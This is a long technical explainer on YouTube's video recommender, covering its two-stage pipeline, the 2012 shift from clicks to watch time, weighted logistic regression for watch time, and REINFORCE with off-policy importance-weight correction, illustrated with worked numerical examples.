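# YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender: off-policy correction, long-term objectives and the dispute over its influence on viewers

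## How a video recommender works and learns

YouTube's recommender system chooses the videos that appear on the site's homepage and in the "Up next" list beside a playing video. Google engineers first built it to predict what a viewer would click, and later how long the viewer would watch. From about 2018 they also trained part of it by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own choices. The method they used, REINFORCE, credits a recommendation with the viewing that follows it as well as the click it gets. People disagree about whether a recommender that learns this way changes what viewers like, and whether YouTube's recommendations have drawn people towards extreme politics. Both questions depend on details of how the system picks videos and what it learns from.

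### From the catalogue to the page

YouTube has billions of videos, far too many for a precise model to score while the homepage loads, so it splits the work. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described two stages in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, and the division has lasted. A candidate generator quickly makes a rough selection from the whole catalogue, and a ranker then scores and orders that selection with a slower, more precise model. According to Google's course for developers, candidate generation cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and the scoring model picks about ten to display. A final step, re-ranking, removes videos the viewer has disliked and can also promote newer ones and keep the page varied.

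Several candidate generators run in parallel. One might select videos similar to the last one watched, while another might use the viewer's subscriptions. The ranker receives their combined list. A video that no generator selects cannot appear, however highly the ranker would have scored it, and a selected video may still be left out in favor of others.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes the REINFORCE model as one of many such generators, choosing among millions of videos and passing its nominations to a separate ranking model before anything reached the homepage or side panel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore calls the surface the REINFORCE model controlled narrow. This limits what later evidence can prove, because results about the model concern only one part of the pipeline,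 while studies of the videos YouTube shows people concern all of it.

YouTube has since applied reinforcement learning to ranking also. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a large model that predicts several viewer behaviours for each candidate video, and a very small network, with roughly ten thousand parameters, that learns by reinforcement to rank the candidates from those predictions. YouTube launched this system on the watch page and later on the homepage and Shorts. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the watch-page ranker as a reinforcement-learning model. Candidate generation has changed too. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a generator built from Google's Gemini language models alongside an existing one, whose development it traces back to the work of Chen and colleagues.

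After the page loads, the system logs whether the viewer clicks something or leaves. In its leaflet, YouTube sorts viewers' responses into appeal (whether they choose the video), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and survey answers). The logs become training data for later versions of the system.

### Predicting a response and choosing an action

Much of this machinery predicts how viewers will respond to a video. Engineers take logged cases in which the system showed a video, note whether the viewer clicked and how long they watched, and fit a model to predict those outcomes from the information available beforehand. This is supervised learning, in which every training example includes the right answer, and engineers can check the model by measuring its errors on new cases. The system must then use the predictions to decide what to show. Wu and colleagues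 report that most deployed systems do this with a hand-built formula, such as a weighted sum of the predictions, and that engineers then search for good weights.

A reinforcement-learning recommender learns from a log of past choices. Each row records how one choice turned out, but not which video would have been best for that viewer, so the program has to work out from many such scores which choices to make more often. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) names trial and error and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish the method from other machine learning. Of the two, delayed reward caused the trouble in YouTube's case. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls the usual practice myopic because it estimates the viewer's immediate response and leaves out the effect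 on what the viewer does later.

A myopic recommender, such as a supervised model followed by a sorting step, still determines what people see. What they see tonight may well influence what they watch next month, even though the model's training score doesn't measure that influence.

### One session in numbers

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. Its parts are easiest to see in a session small enough to work out by hand, here with invented figures.

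The *state* is the system's summary of the viewer's history and present context. In the model of Chen and colleagues, it is a list of numbers that a neural network updates after each event, taking in the page, the device and the time. The *action* is the video to recommend, in this session either a reel of comedy clips or the first episode of a series on baking bread. The *reward* is the score for one recommendation, here the minutes watched. (Chen and colleagues disclose only that YouTube's real reward reflects different user activities and is zero for a recommended video that isn't clicked.) The *policy* is the rule that gives each video a probability of being recommended in a given state, say 0.7 for the clips and 0.3 for the baking episode.

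Suppose that a viewer who gets the clips watches for 12 minutes and closes the app. A viewer who gets the bread episode watches for 8 minutes, accepts the next recommendation and watches that for 10, then watches a third video for 6. The *return* of the first recommendation is its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Each later reward shrinks by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

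$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bread episode has a return of $8 + 0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.81 \cdot 6 = 21.86$. Other discount factors give other verdicts:

| Discount factor | Return of the clips | Return of the bread episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 21.86 |

The viewers behave identically in all three rows, so the engineers' choice of $\gamma$ alone determines which video counts as the better recommendation. Engineers can also limit the sum to a fixed period into the future, called the *horizon*.

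Learning means moving probability towards actions with higher returns. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the policy above has an average return of $0.7 \cdot 12 + 0.3 \cdot 21.86 = 14.96$, and swapping the two probabilities raises that to 18.90. REINFORCE makes such shifts in small steps, raising the probability of a logged action more when the return that followed it was larger. Value-based methods instead estimate the return of each action in each state and favour the actions with the highest estimates. The method of Ie and colleagues and the present watch-page ranker both work this way.

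The return adds up the rewards that follow a recommendation, including some that the recommendation may not have caused. Someone who already planned to bake that weekend might have searched for the second episode anyway, but the first recommendation would still be credited. Wu and colleagues try to remove some of this excess credit. They estimate how much reward follows when a viewer leaves a page without clicking, since that viewer may well come back through another page, and they credit a video only with the reward above that estimate.

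The state changes after the bread episode because the history has a new entry, so a change in state does not by itself mean that the viewer's tastes have changed.

### When one choice affects the next

In the example, the bread episode is the better choice only because of what happens after it. A *contextual bandit*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), doesn't account for those later effects. It receives a description of the viewer, picks a video, collects a reward, and treats the next visit as unaffected by that choice. It still learns by trial, but it scores each choice alone, so with minutes watched as the reward it would pick the clips. Full reinforcement learning also accounts for how an action changes the probabilities of the states that come next, and includes the rewards expected from those states in the action's value. Lin and colleagues consider the two different enough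 to leave bandits out of their survey.

In practice, the distinction between bandits and reinforcement learning is less clear. If engineers define a bandit's reward as all the minutes watched in the rest of the session, it will favour the bread too, without accounting for how one state leads to another. A system described as reinforcement learning, meanwhile, reduces to a bandit when $\gamma$ is zero. The simulations that Chen and colleagues ran to illustrate their method are simpler still, because the reward does not depend on the viewer's state and the actions do not change that state. A reader therefore can't tell much from the label "reinforcement learning" about how much of a viewer's future the training took into account, and needs to know the reward, the discount factor and the horizon.

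### What the logs leave out

A program that learns a board game can play against itself as often as its designers like. A video recommender cannot practice this way, according to Chen and colleagues, because simulating viewers realistically is unworkable. It therefore has to show a video to a real person to learn the reward for showing it.

Training therefore runs mostly on logs, which record responses only to the videos that some earlier version of the system chose to show. In 10,000 logged homepages for viewers much like the one above, the clips might lead on 9,000, the bread episode on 50, and a lecture on chess endgames on none. The estimate of how these viewers respond to the clips would be reliable, but the estimate for the bread episode would rest on only 50 homepages, and the system would have no data on the chess lecture, even though these viewers might love it.

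The uneven counts also bias the model. Each showing of the bread episode has nearly twice the return of a showing of the clips, but the clips appear in the data 180 times as often, so a model that only adds up credit will keep favoring them. Chen and colleagues correct for this with importance weights, which make a logged response count for more when the new policy would choose that video more often than the old systems did. Weighting can't supply the missing responses to the chess lecture, because someone has to see it first, so engineers add some randomness to what they show. Wu and colleagues occasionally promote a random candidate to the top of the page and use the responses to check their model on data that depend less on its own choices. These random picks still come only from videos that a candidate generator has already nominated.

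### What an A/B test measures

YouTube relies on A/B tests to judge which of two recommenders is better. Logs are a poor guide because they don't show what each viewer would have done under the other recommender. In an A/B test, engineers randomly assign users to the current system or a changed version, run both over the same days and compare the averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

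The differences in results between versions of a recommender are usually small. In an experiment lasting about a week, Wu and colleagues compared the first version of their learned ranking function with the hand-built formula it replaced. Their main measure of long-term satisfaction rose by 0.21% with the new function, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%.

To test their language-model generator, He and colleagues gave the control system an equal number of extra nominations from the best existing generator. Any additional generator enlarges the pool of candidates, so they could not have learned much from a comparison with an unchanged system. Compared with this stronger control, views of long-form videos rose by 0.80% and the satisfaction metric by 0.06%.

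Systems that learn from their users also have the problem that data from one group can train the model that serves another. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether adding some randomness to recommendations would produce better training data. They split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, and gave partly random recommendations only to the last group. They trained one model on data from the first and second groups and another on data from the first and third, so that both had the same amount of data. Watch time rose by 0.07% in the group with randomness.

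Such a figure is an average over the users in the test, on the metric the engineers picked, for the days the test ran, relative to the system then in production. Chen and colleagues warn that their successive experiments do not share a fixed baseline, since every launch changes the data from which the next model learns. An average close to zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions on small groups of viewers. A test of one recommender against another does not measure how either affects people compared with no recommender at all.

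### Three questions

Arguments about YouTube's recommender tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

The definition of the reward, the discount factor and the horizon show what the objective rewards, to the extent that YouTube has published them. A reward measured in minutes counts 6 minutes of attentive viewing the same as 6 minutes of a video playing unwatched. YouTube's engineers know that their reward is a proxy. Wang and colleagues explain that the watch-page ranker trains on a reward built from behaviour within sessions, while its designers judge it by separate "north star" metrics in live tests. They add that the match between the two is "not guaranteed", so a model can improve on a badly defined reward while serving its viewers worse.

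A training method can fail to find a policy that would score very well under its objective. For example, a month of bread videos might turn a casual viewer into a devoted baker who watches for an hour a day. To discover this, the method would need logs that contain such months, a return that counts minutes watched weeks later, and a way to separate the effect of the recommendations from everything else in the viewer's life. A candidate generator is even more limited, because the ranker determines which videos finally appear on the page.

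You can't tell how a recommender affects viewers just from its training method and objective. A recommender trained only to get clicks could shift people's tastes as a side effect, and one whose objective rewards shifting them could fail to do so. The effects have to be measured in the viewers themselves. An A/B test can do this for watch time over a week or so. To measure changes in tastes or political beliefs, researchers have to follow the same people for longer and ask them about things that click logs don't record.

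## From clicks to watch time

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same page, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos would also see sports and music. Few people watched those recommendations, according to a 2021 post for YouTube by Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of the site's search and recommendations in 2011. Most viewing came from searches and links on other sites.

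### Videos that people watch together

The next system used each viewer's own history. *The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system counted how often people watched two videos in the same session. It then divided that count by a measure of the videos' popularity, because otherwise a big hit would look related to everything. For the homepage, it started from the videos a viewer had recently watched or liked, gathered the most closely related ones, ranked them by general quality and fit with the viewer's tastes, and finally made sure the page was varied.

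This works without analyzing what is in the videos. In the interview *YouTube Algorithm Basics* (AI Podcast Clips), Goodrow describes a researcher who was sure that YouTube served bilingual people badly. She searched in Turkish for a video about making baklava, and the suggestions beside it were also in Turkish. No engineer had written a rule about languages. People who watch one Turkish video tend to watch others, so the counts of video pairs reflected the shared language.

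Davidson and colleagues judged the system by several measures, including the click-through rate (the share of displayed videos that people click), the number of clicks that led to someone watching a substantial part of the video, and session length. So YouTube's engineers already knew in 2010 that people don't always watch much of what they click. But when Goodrow took over in early 2011, the team put views above all else, and its engineers had used machine learning to make the recommender maximize clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

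### What a click measures

A viewer clicks before seeing any of the video, so the click is a response to the title and the thumbnail (the small still picture that advertises it), which the uploader chooses. Goodrow told WNYC Studios in 2012 about a boxing video whose thumbnail shows one fighter knocking out the other, but which contains only a person talking about the fight. The interview also covered the "Reply Girls", who copied the tags of popular videos so that their own would appear alongside, and used cleavage in the thumbnail to get clicks.

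Suppose someone wants to see the knockout, and the first four videos they try show people talking in their living rooms. The fifth has the footage. This viewer has clicked five times, but would have clicked only once if the footage had been recommended first. A recommender judged by clicks therefore scores five times as high for frustrating the viewer. Goodrow told Business Insider that his team noticed this pattern after the first surge in views, with people hopping from video to video instead of finishing any.

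Clicks were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing YouTube wanted, which was for people to find videos they liked. The proxy works tolerably while uploaders choose honest titles and thumbnails. But views brought in advertising money, so uploaders had a reason to raise the click rate by whatever means worked, and a model trained on clicks would then promote the videos that did this best. Some people made a living from it. Goodrow recalls a phone call, after YouTube changed the system, from a creator who had quit his job to make such videos and was now afraid for his mortgage. (The creator didn't call his videos misleading, Goodrow admits. That was Goodrow's word.)

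### The change of March 2012

In March 2012 YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become the leading signal for suggestions on the homepage and beside the player, though clicks would still count. It compared the old system to judging television shows by how many people land on them while flipping through channels. Business Insider dates the switch to March 15. In October YouTube began to rank search results by time watched as well.

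Views fell by about 20% in a day. Better recommendations could explain the drop, because a boxing fan who finds the right footage on the first try instead of the fifth generates four fewer views and loses nothing. But views would also fall if the new recommendations were worse and people gave up. To distinguish the two, you need to know what happened to total viewing time, and the accounts from 2012 conflict on that.

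In August of that year YouTube reported that total watch time on the site had risen immediately and was still rising, but it gave no figures. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* also reported that people were watching each video for longer, 3.95 minutes on average against 3.39 in January, but it reported a fall in both total watch time and views. Softpedia's figures are at least consistent with each other, since with 20% fewer views, minutes per view would have to rise by 25% to keep total watch time level, and they rose by only 17%. But this compares a one-day drop in views with an average that changed over several months, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

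Data from the measurement firm comScore provide a partial outside check. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* reports that, by comScore's count, YouTube's share of online video views was 33.2% in September 2012, the lowest in more than three years. But an analyst cited in the article found that time per viewer had grown over the year.

YouTube's main reason for the change was that people who keep watching are probably getting something they like. In the August post, it also noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had a lot of room to grow, and that more viewing meant more revenue for its partners. Goodrow also told Business Insider that longer stays leave room for more ads. In 2012 these reasons mostly agreed, because a video that people abandon after four seconds is of little use to the viewer or the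 advertiser, but they conflict when a video keeps someone watching who would rather have stopped.

Creators soon began to guess at the new rules. By August some were making their videos shorter, to raise the percentage that people watched, and others were making them longer, to get more minutes of watch time. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire. Thumbnails still mattered, because a video gets no watch time until somebody clicks it. A thumbnail that doubles the clicks also doubles the watch time if the extra viewers stay as long as the others.

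### A billion hours a day

Watch time also became the company's growth target. Efrati reports in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that in the fall of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his lieutenants decided to raise viewing about tenfold, to a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. That would equal about 20% of the time people spent watching television.

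YouTube's August post put viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, at the start. The Next Web's *YouTube says people now watch 1 billion hours of video* (2017) puts daily viewing at 300 million hours in late 2014 and over 500 million in 2015. YouTube's *You know what’s cool?* (2017) announced that it had passed a billion during 2016. Business Insider's figure of 50% growth a year fits the earlier growth, since three years at that rate would turn 130 million hours into about 440 million. The last doubling must have been faster. These totals don't isolate the effect of the ranking change because they also reflect any growth in the number of viewers and videos.

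The target influenced what people inside the company worked on. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and build software, including the recommender. In February 2026, a lawyer in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction questioned Goodrow about the billion hours. Goodrow answered that YouTube was "not designed to maximise time" but to give people value, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. The lawyer showed him company documents that treated engagement as a priority. YouTube appealed the jury's verdict that July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

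A company that wants its viewers to get value may still train its ranker on minutes watched if it believes they are a good sign of value. The engineers' own paper is the best source for what the ranker predicted.

### Turning a click model into a watch-time model

Covington and colleagues trained their ranker to predict expected watch time per impression (one showing of one video to one viewer). They cite clickbait as a reason not to rank by click-through rate. Their method slightly modifies logistic regression, the standard tool for predicting whether something will happen.

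Logistic regression computes a score $x$ from the available information, here from facts about the viewer and the video, and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^x$$

Take 1,000 similar impressions with 20 clicks. An ordinary click model learns odds of 20 to 980, or about 0.020.

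Covington and colleagues instead weight each clicked example by the time the viewer spent watching, and leave each unclicked example with a weight of 1. A click followed by five minutes of viewing now counts as much as five clicks followed by one minute each. Write $N$ for the number of impressions, $k$ for the number of clicks and $T_i$ for the minutes watched after click $i$. For a group of similar impressions, training looks for the $p$ that minimizes

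$$L = -\Big(\sum_i T_i\Big)\log p \;-\; (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

The first term pulls $p$ up with a force that depends on the minutes watched, and the second pulls it down with a force that depends on the impressions nobody clicked. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where they balance:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}$$

This is close to the quantity we want, the true average watch time per impression, $E[T]$, which is the same sum divided by $N$ instead of $N-k$. If $P = k/N$ is the click rate, the learned odds equal $E[T]/(1-P)$, which is about $E[T](1+P)$ for small $P$. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, an independent write-up, gives a more detailed derivation.

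If the 20 clicks above led to a total of 100 minutes of viewing, the learned odds are $100/980 = 0.102$. The true average is $100/1000 = 0.100$ minutes per impression, so the model's estimate is 2% too high. The model's $p$ is no longer the probability of a click. To rank a page, the system computes $e^x$ for each candidate and uses it as an estimate of minutes watched per impression.

The approximation gets worse as the click rate rises. Suppose 40% of viewers click one video and watch for 5 minutes, while 5% click another and watch for 50. The second video gets more watch time per impression, 2.5 minutes against 2.0. But the learned odds are $2.0/0.6 = 3.33$ for the first and $2.5/0.95 = 2.63$ for the second, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. When click rates are only a few percent, this happens only if the two videos have nearly the same watch time per impression.

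The real network never gets 1,000 identical impressions, so it has to generalize across different viewers and videos, and its estimates also contain ordinary prediction error. The formula also wasn't quite the whole objective. Covington and colleagues kept adjusting the final ranking objective in response to A/B tests, though they describe it as generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

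### Three videos

Three invented videos illustrate the difference between the two objectives. Video A has an enticing thumbnail but no worthwhile content; 10% of viewers click, and they leave after half a minute. Video B is a decent tutorial that 4% click and watch for 6 minutes. Only 3% click video C, but it plays for 40 minutes, part of that time with nobody watching, and the viewers later regret choosing it.

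| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes watched per 1,000 impressions | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 0.056 |
| B | 40 | 240 | 0.250 |
| C | 30 | 1,200 | 1.237 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first. Ranking by watch time moves A to the bottom, as YouTube intended with the 2012 change, but puts C first by a wide margin, so neither objective puts B first. C would still beat B on watch time if only 7 viewers in 1,000 clicked it.

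Goodrow has written about staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In a podcast interview, he also described flicking through television channels at night and wishing afterwards that he had gone to bed. Watch time alone can't distinguish those nights from ones he enjoyed, so YouTube later used viewer surveys to measure "valued watch time".

C also gains from its length. In its March announcement, YouTube told creators that it didn't matter whether their videos lasted one minute or one hour, but a one-minute video can add at most about a minute of watch time per click (unless people replay it), however much viewers like it. A long video can add far more if people keep watching. The Pew Research Center found in 2018 that recommendations drifted towards longer videos, as Tubefilter (2018) reports. Its researchers made 174,117 "random walks", each starting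 from a random video on a popular English-language channel and moving on through the recommendations, and the average video length rose from 9:31 to 14:50. This is what one would expect from a watch-time objective, but it isn't proof, since the recommended videos were also very popular, and popular videos may simply be longer than a random upload. The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) argues that the switch to watch time helped far-right creators, partly because many of them already made long videos.

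### Still one video at a time

The 2016 objective weights each click only by the minutes watched of the clicked video. In the earlier example session, a click on the bread episode would get a weight of 8, against 12 for the comedy clips. The 16 minutes watched after the bread episode enter the training data only as weights on the two later videos. If viewers click the clips and the bread episode equally often, the ranker puts the clips first. In the terms of that example, the reward is minutes watched and the discount factor is zero.

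This seems to conflict with YouTube's August 2012 claim that it focused on watch time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", and optimized for how a video contributes to a longer session. YouTube didn't publish a formula, so the 2012 system may have used some measure of the session that the 2016 ranker lacked. Alternatively, engineers may have accounted for later views when choosing between versions of the site. If they compare two versions by total watch time, the version that shows more bread episodes gets credit for all 24 minutes, even though the model in each version learns from single videos. But the engineers can only choose among the versions they build, and the model never learns which videos lead to more viewing.

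Covington and colleagues gave the ranker information about the viewer's history, such as how many videos they had already watched from the same channel, so watching one bread episode could raise the score of the next. But the ranker did not take that later effect into account when it scored the first episode.

The same limit hides part of the damage done by video C. If its viewers go to bed at two in the morning and stay away from YouTube the next evening, the lost minutes do not appear in the training data, because people who stay away produce no impressions. A return that included the next day would count that loss, but not the regret of viewers who came back anyway.

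## Learning from logged recommendations: REINFORCE with off-policy correction

YouTube's 2016 ranker gave a video no credit for anything people watched after it. In December 2018, Chen and colleagues described a candidate generator that does, by crediting each recommendation with rewards over a window of 4 to 10 hours. It learns by REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Paul Covington, first author on the 2016 paper, also worked on this one, which the team presented at a conference on web search and data mining in February 2019.

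REINFORCE assumes that a program learns from the results of its own choices, but YouTube's logs mostly record the choices of other programs. Much of the paper by Chen and colleagues deals with that mismatch. A value-based method would have handled such logs more easily, but they decided against one because these methods need a lot of tuning and tend to become unstable when a neural network estimates the values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that Chen and colleagues didn't report any test comparing the two approaches.

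### The REINFORCE gradient

A policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. To improve the policy, training needs the gradient of the average return $J$, which is the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises $J$ fastest. For a single state, in which video $a$ has return $R(a)$,

$$J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a)$$

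YouTube can't compute the second sum directly, because it covers every video in the catalogue and nobody knows the returns of most of them. But the derivative of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

Each term now contains the probability that the policy picks $a$, so the sum is an average over the policy's picks. A program can estimate that average by recommending videos, recording the return of each one, multiplying each return by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ for that video, and averaging the results. In a session with many recommendations, the program does this at every step $t$, using the discounted return $R_t$ from that step onwards.

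In the earlier example, the policy recommends the comedy clips with probability 0.7 and the bread episode with probability 0.3, and their returns are 12 and 21.86. Suppose each video has a score and the policy turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Showing the clips once then raises their score by $12 \cdot 0.3 = 3.6$ and lowers the bread episode's score by the same amount (all changes here are multiplied by a small step size). Showing the bread episode once raises its score by $21.86 \cdot 0.7 = 15.3$. The policy shows the clips more often, but the bread episode's score still rises by an average of $0.3 \cdot 15.3 - 0.7 \cdot 3.6 = 2.07$ per recommendation.

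### Learning from another system's choices

This calculation relies on the clips appearing 70% of the time and the bread 30%, as the policy itself would choose. The logs don't meet this condition. YouTube collects data every several hours, and training changes the policy many times before engineers deploy a new version, so even the model's own logs come from an older policy. The logs also include responses to videos from quite different recommenders. Chen and colleagues call the mixture of all these systems the behaviour policy, written $\beta$.

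If a program averages $R\,\nabla\log\pi$ over choices made by $\beta$, it maximizes the wrong function, $\sum_a \beta(a)R(a)\log\pi(a)$. The policy that maximizes this function gives each video a probability proportional to $\beta(a)R(a)$, so a video becomes more likely to be picked if it appeared often in the log, as well as if it has a high return. Of the 10,000 logged homepages in the earlier example, the clips led on 9,000 and the bread on 50. Multiplying these counts by the videos' returns gives 108,000 and 1,093, so between the two videos the new policy would pick the clips 99% of the time.

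Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each logged example by $\pi(a)/\beta(a)$. When the program averages over $\beta$'s choices, the two $\beta$s cancel:

$$\sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

For the policy that picks the clips with probability 0.7, the weight on the clips is $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$, and the weight on the bread is $0.3/0.005 = 60$. The weighted returns add up to 84,000 for the clips and 65,580 for the bread. These are the totals this policy would produce on average if it were run on 10,000 homepages.

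The cancellation only works for videos that $\beta$ sometimes chooses. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition common support. The old policy must have given some probability to every action that the new policy might choose. The chess lecture from the earlier example, which never appeared, fails this condition.

### Ten videos

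Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of ten items, in which item $i$ always gives a reward of $i$. The old policy chooses item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so it picks the worst item, item 1, about 18% of the time and the best, item 10, less than 2% of the time. They train one policy on these choices without importance weights and another with them.

| | Old policy | Learned without correction | Learned with correction |
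|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of item 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Probability of item 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Probability of item 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Mean reward | 4 | 5.5 | 10 |

The probabilities in the middle column are $i(11-i)/220$, the old probabilities multiplied by the rewards and rescaled to add up to 1. They peak at items 5 and 6, which are mediocre but reasonably common in the logs. With the correction, training approaches the optimum shown in the last column.

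Training without correction still raises the mean reward from 4 to 5.5. Liang and Vlassis (2022) explain why in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*. As long as no reward is negative, the uncorrected objective is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward, and the bound is exact at the old policy. A new policy that raises the bound therefore has an expected reward at least as high as the old one's. If the new policy produced all the next logs, a second round of uncorrected training would raise the mean to about 6.6 and a third to about 7.3. Uncorrected learning would eventually settle on item 10, but slowly, because each round multiplies the ratio of its probability to item 9's by only 10/9. On YouTube the progress would be less regular, since other recommenders also add their choices to the logs.

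Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they say the corrected policy reaches the optimum no matter how the data were collected. If the old policy had never chosen item 10, the logged data would have contained no record of its reward for the correction to use.

### Correcting a whole session

In the simulation, one choice has no effect on the next. In a real session, the new policy would lead viewers into different states, and it would also make different recommendations later on. The exact weight for a recommendation at step $t$ has a factor for each of these differences:

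$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \cdot \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the new policy brings viewers to state $s$, and $d^{\beta}(s)$ is how often the old systems do. The middle factor is the ordinary weight for the current recommendation. The product at the end covers every later recommendation in the session.

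These weights are correct on average but vary enormously. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old systems to make each of ten later recommendations, the probability ratios multiply to 1,024, and if it is half as likely, they multiply to 1/1,024. A few sessions would then dominate training, so the estimated gradient would depend mostly on which sessions happened to be in the batch.

Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the middle factor:

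$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This drops the corrections for visited states and for later choices. $R_t$ still adds up the later rewards, so a bread episode that leads to more viewing gets credit for it. But the old systems chose what came next in the logged sessions, so training in effect estimates how well a recommendation does if the new policy makes that one choice and the old systems make all the rest.

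An example shows when this goes wrong. Suppose that viewers watch a comedy sketch for 6 minutes and whatever follows it for 10, for a return of 16 without discounting. They watch the first lesson of a Spanish course for only 3 minutes, but watch the second for 30 if it comes next. The old systems follow the first lesson with the second only 2% of the time, and otherwise show something that people watch for 10 minutes. The average logged return of the first lesson is then $3 + 0.02 \cdot 30 + 0.98 \cdot 10 = 13.4$, so training pushes the policy towards the sketch. A policy that always showed the two lessons in order would get 33 minutes. The full weight would give the right figure for that policy, because each session with both lessons would count 50 times and the other sessions that began with the first lesson wouldn't count at all.

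Repeated retraining can make up for some of this. Among viewers who have just watched the first lesson, the approximate method correctly learns that the second lesson is the best next video. As the updated policy recommends it more, new logs contain more sessions with both lessons, and the first lesson overtakes the sketch once the second follows it more than 15% of the time. This works only if people are still shown the first lesson in the meantime. The REINFORCE model also only nominates videos, so it can't guarantee that the second lesson appears. Any longer plan, such as gradually changing someone's tastes, would face the same obstacles at each step.

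Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Joshua Achiam and colleagues that limits how much total reward the approximation can lose. The limit grows with the difference between the new policy and the old one, so it guarantees a small loss only when the two are similar. Yet Chen and colleagues reject methods that keep each update close to the old policy, arguing that YouTube's catalogue and users change too quickly for small updates.

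### From a viewing history to probabilities

To compute $\pi(a \mid s)$, the system first needs the viewer's state. The neural network that updates it is recurrent, meaning that it reads the history one event at a time, and the state starts as a list of zeros. After a video with learned description $u$, the new state is

$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, $\tanh$ squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and $W$ is a table of learned weights. The gates $z_t$ and $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the old state and the new video. They control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new video to add. This design, called a chaos-free network, was more stable and cheaper to run than the better-known recurrent networks the team also tried.

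Only videos that earned some reward enter the state, because Chen and colleagues assume that viewers probably didn't notice the others. If two viewers have otherwise identical histories, one who ignored the bread episode on twenty homepages therefore has the same state as one who was never offered it.

The policy is a softmax over the whole catalogue. Every video has a second learned list of numbers $v_a$, and its score is the dot product $s \cdot v_a$, which is high when the video's numbers line up with the viewer's:

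$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,s \cdot v_a / T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,s \cdot v_{a'} / T}}$$

The temperature $T$, normally 1, controls how much probability the policy assigns to high-scoring videos. If three videos score 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a probability of 67% at $T = 1$, 87% at $T = 0.5$ and 51% at $T = 2$.

The denominator has millions of terms, too many to add up for every training example, so the system estimates the sum from a sample of videos. To serve recommendations, it runs a fast approximate search for the videos whose numbers best match the viewer's state and ignores the rest.

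### Estimating the old systems' choices

The importance weight also depends on $\beta$, the probability that the old systems would choose this video for this viewer. A system can record this probability whenever it makes a recommendation. Facebook's Horizon platform does this when it decides whether to send a notification, according to the *Survey*. Chen and colleagues couldn't, because they didn't control many of the recommenders that fed YouTube's logs.

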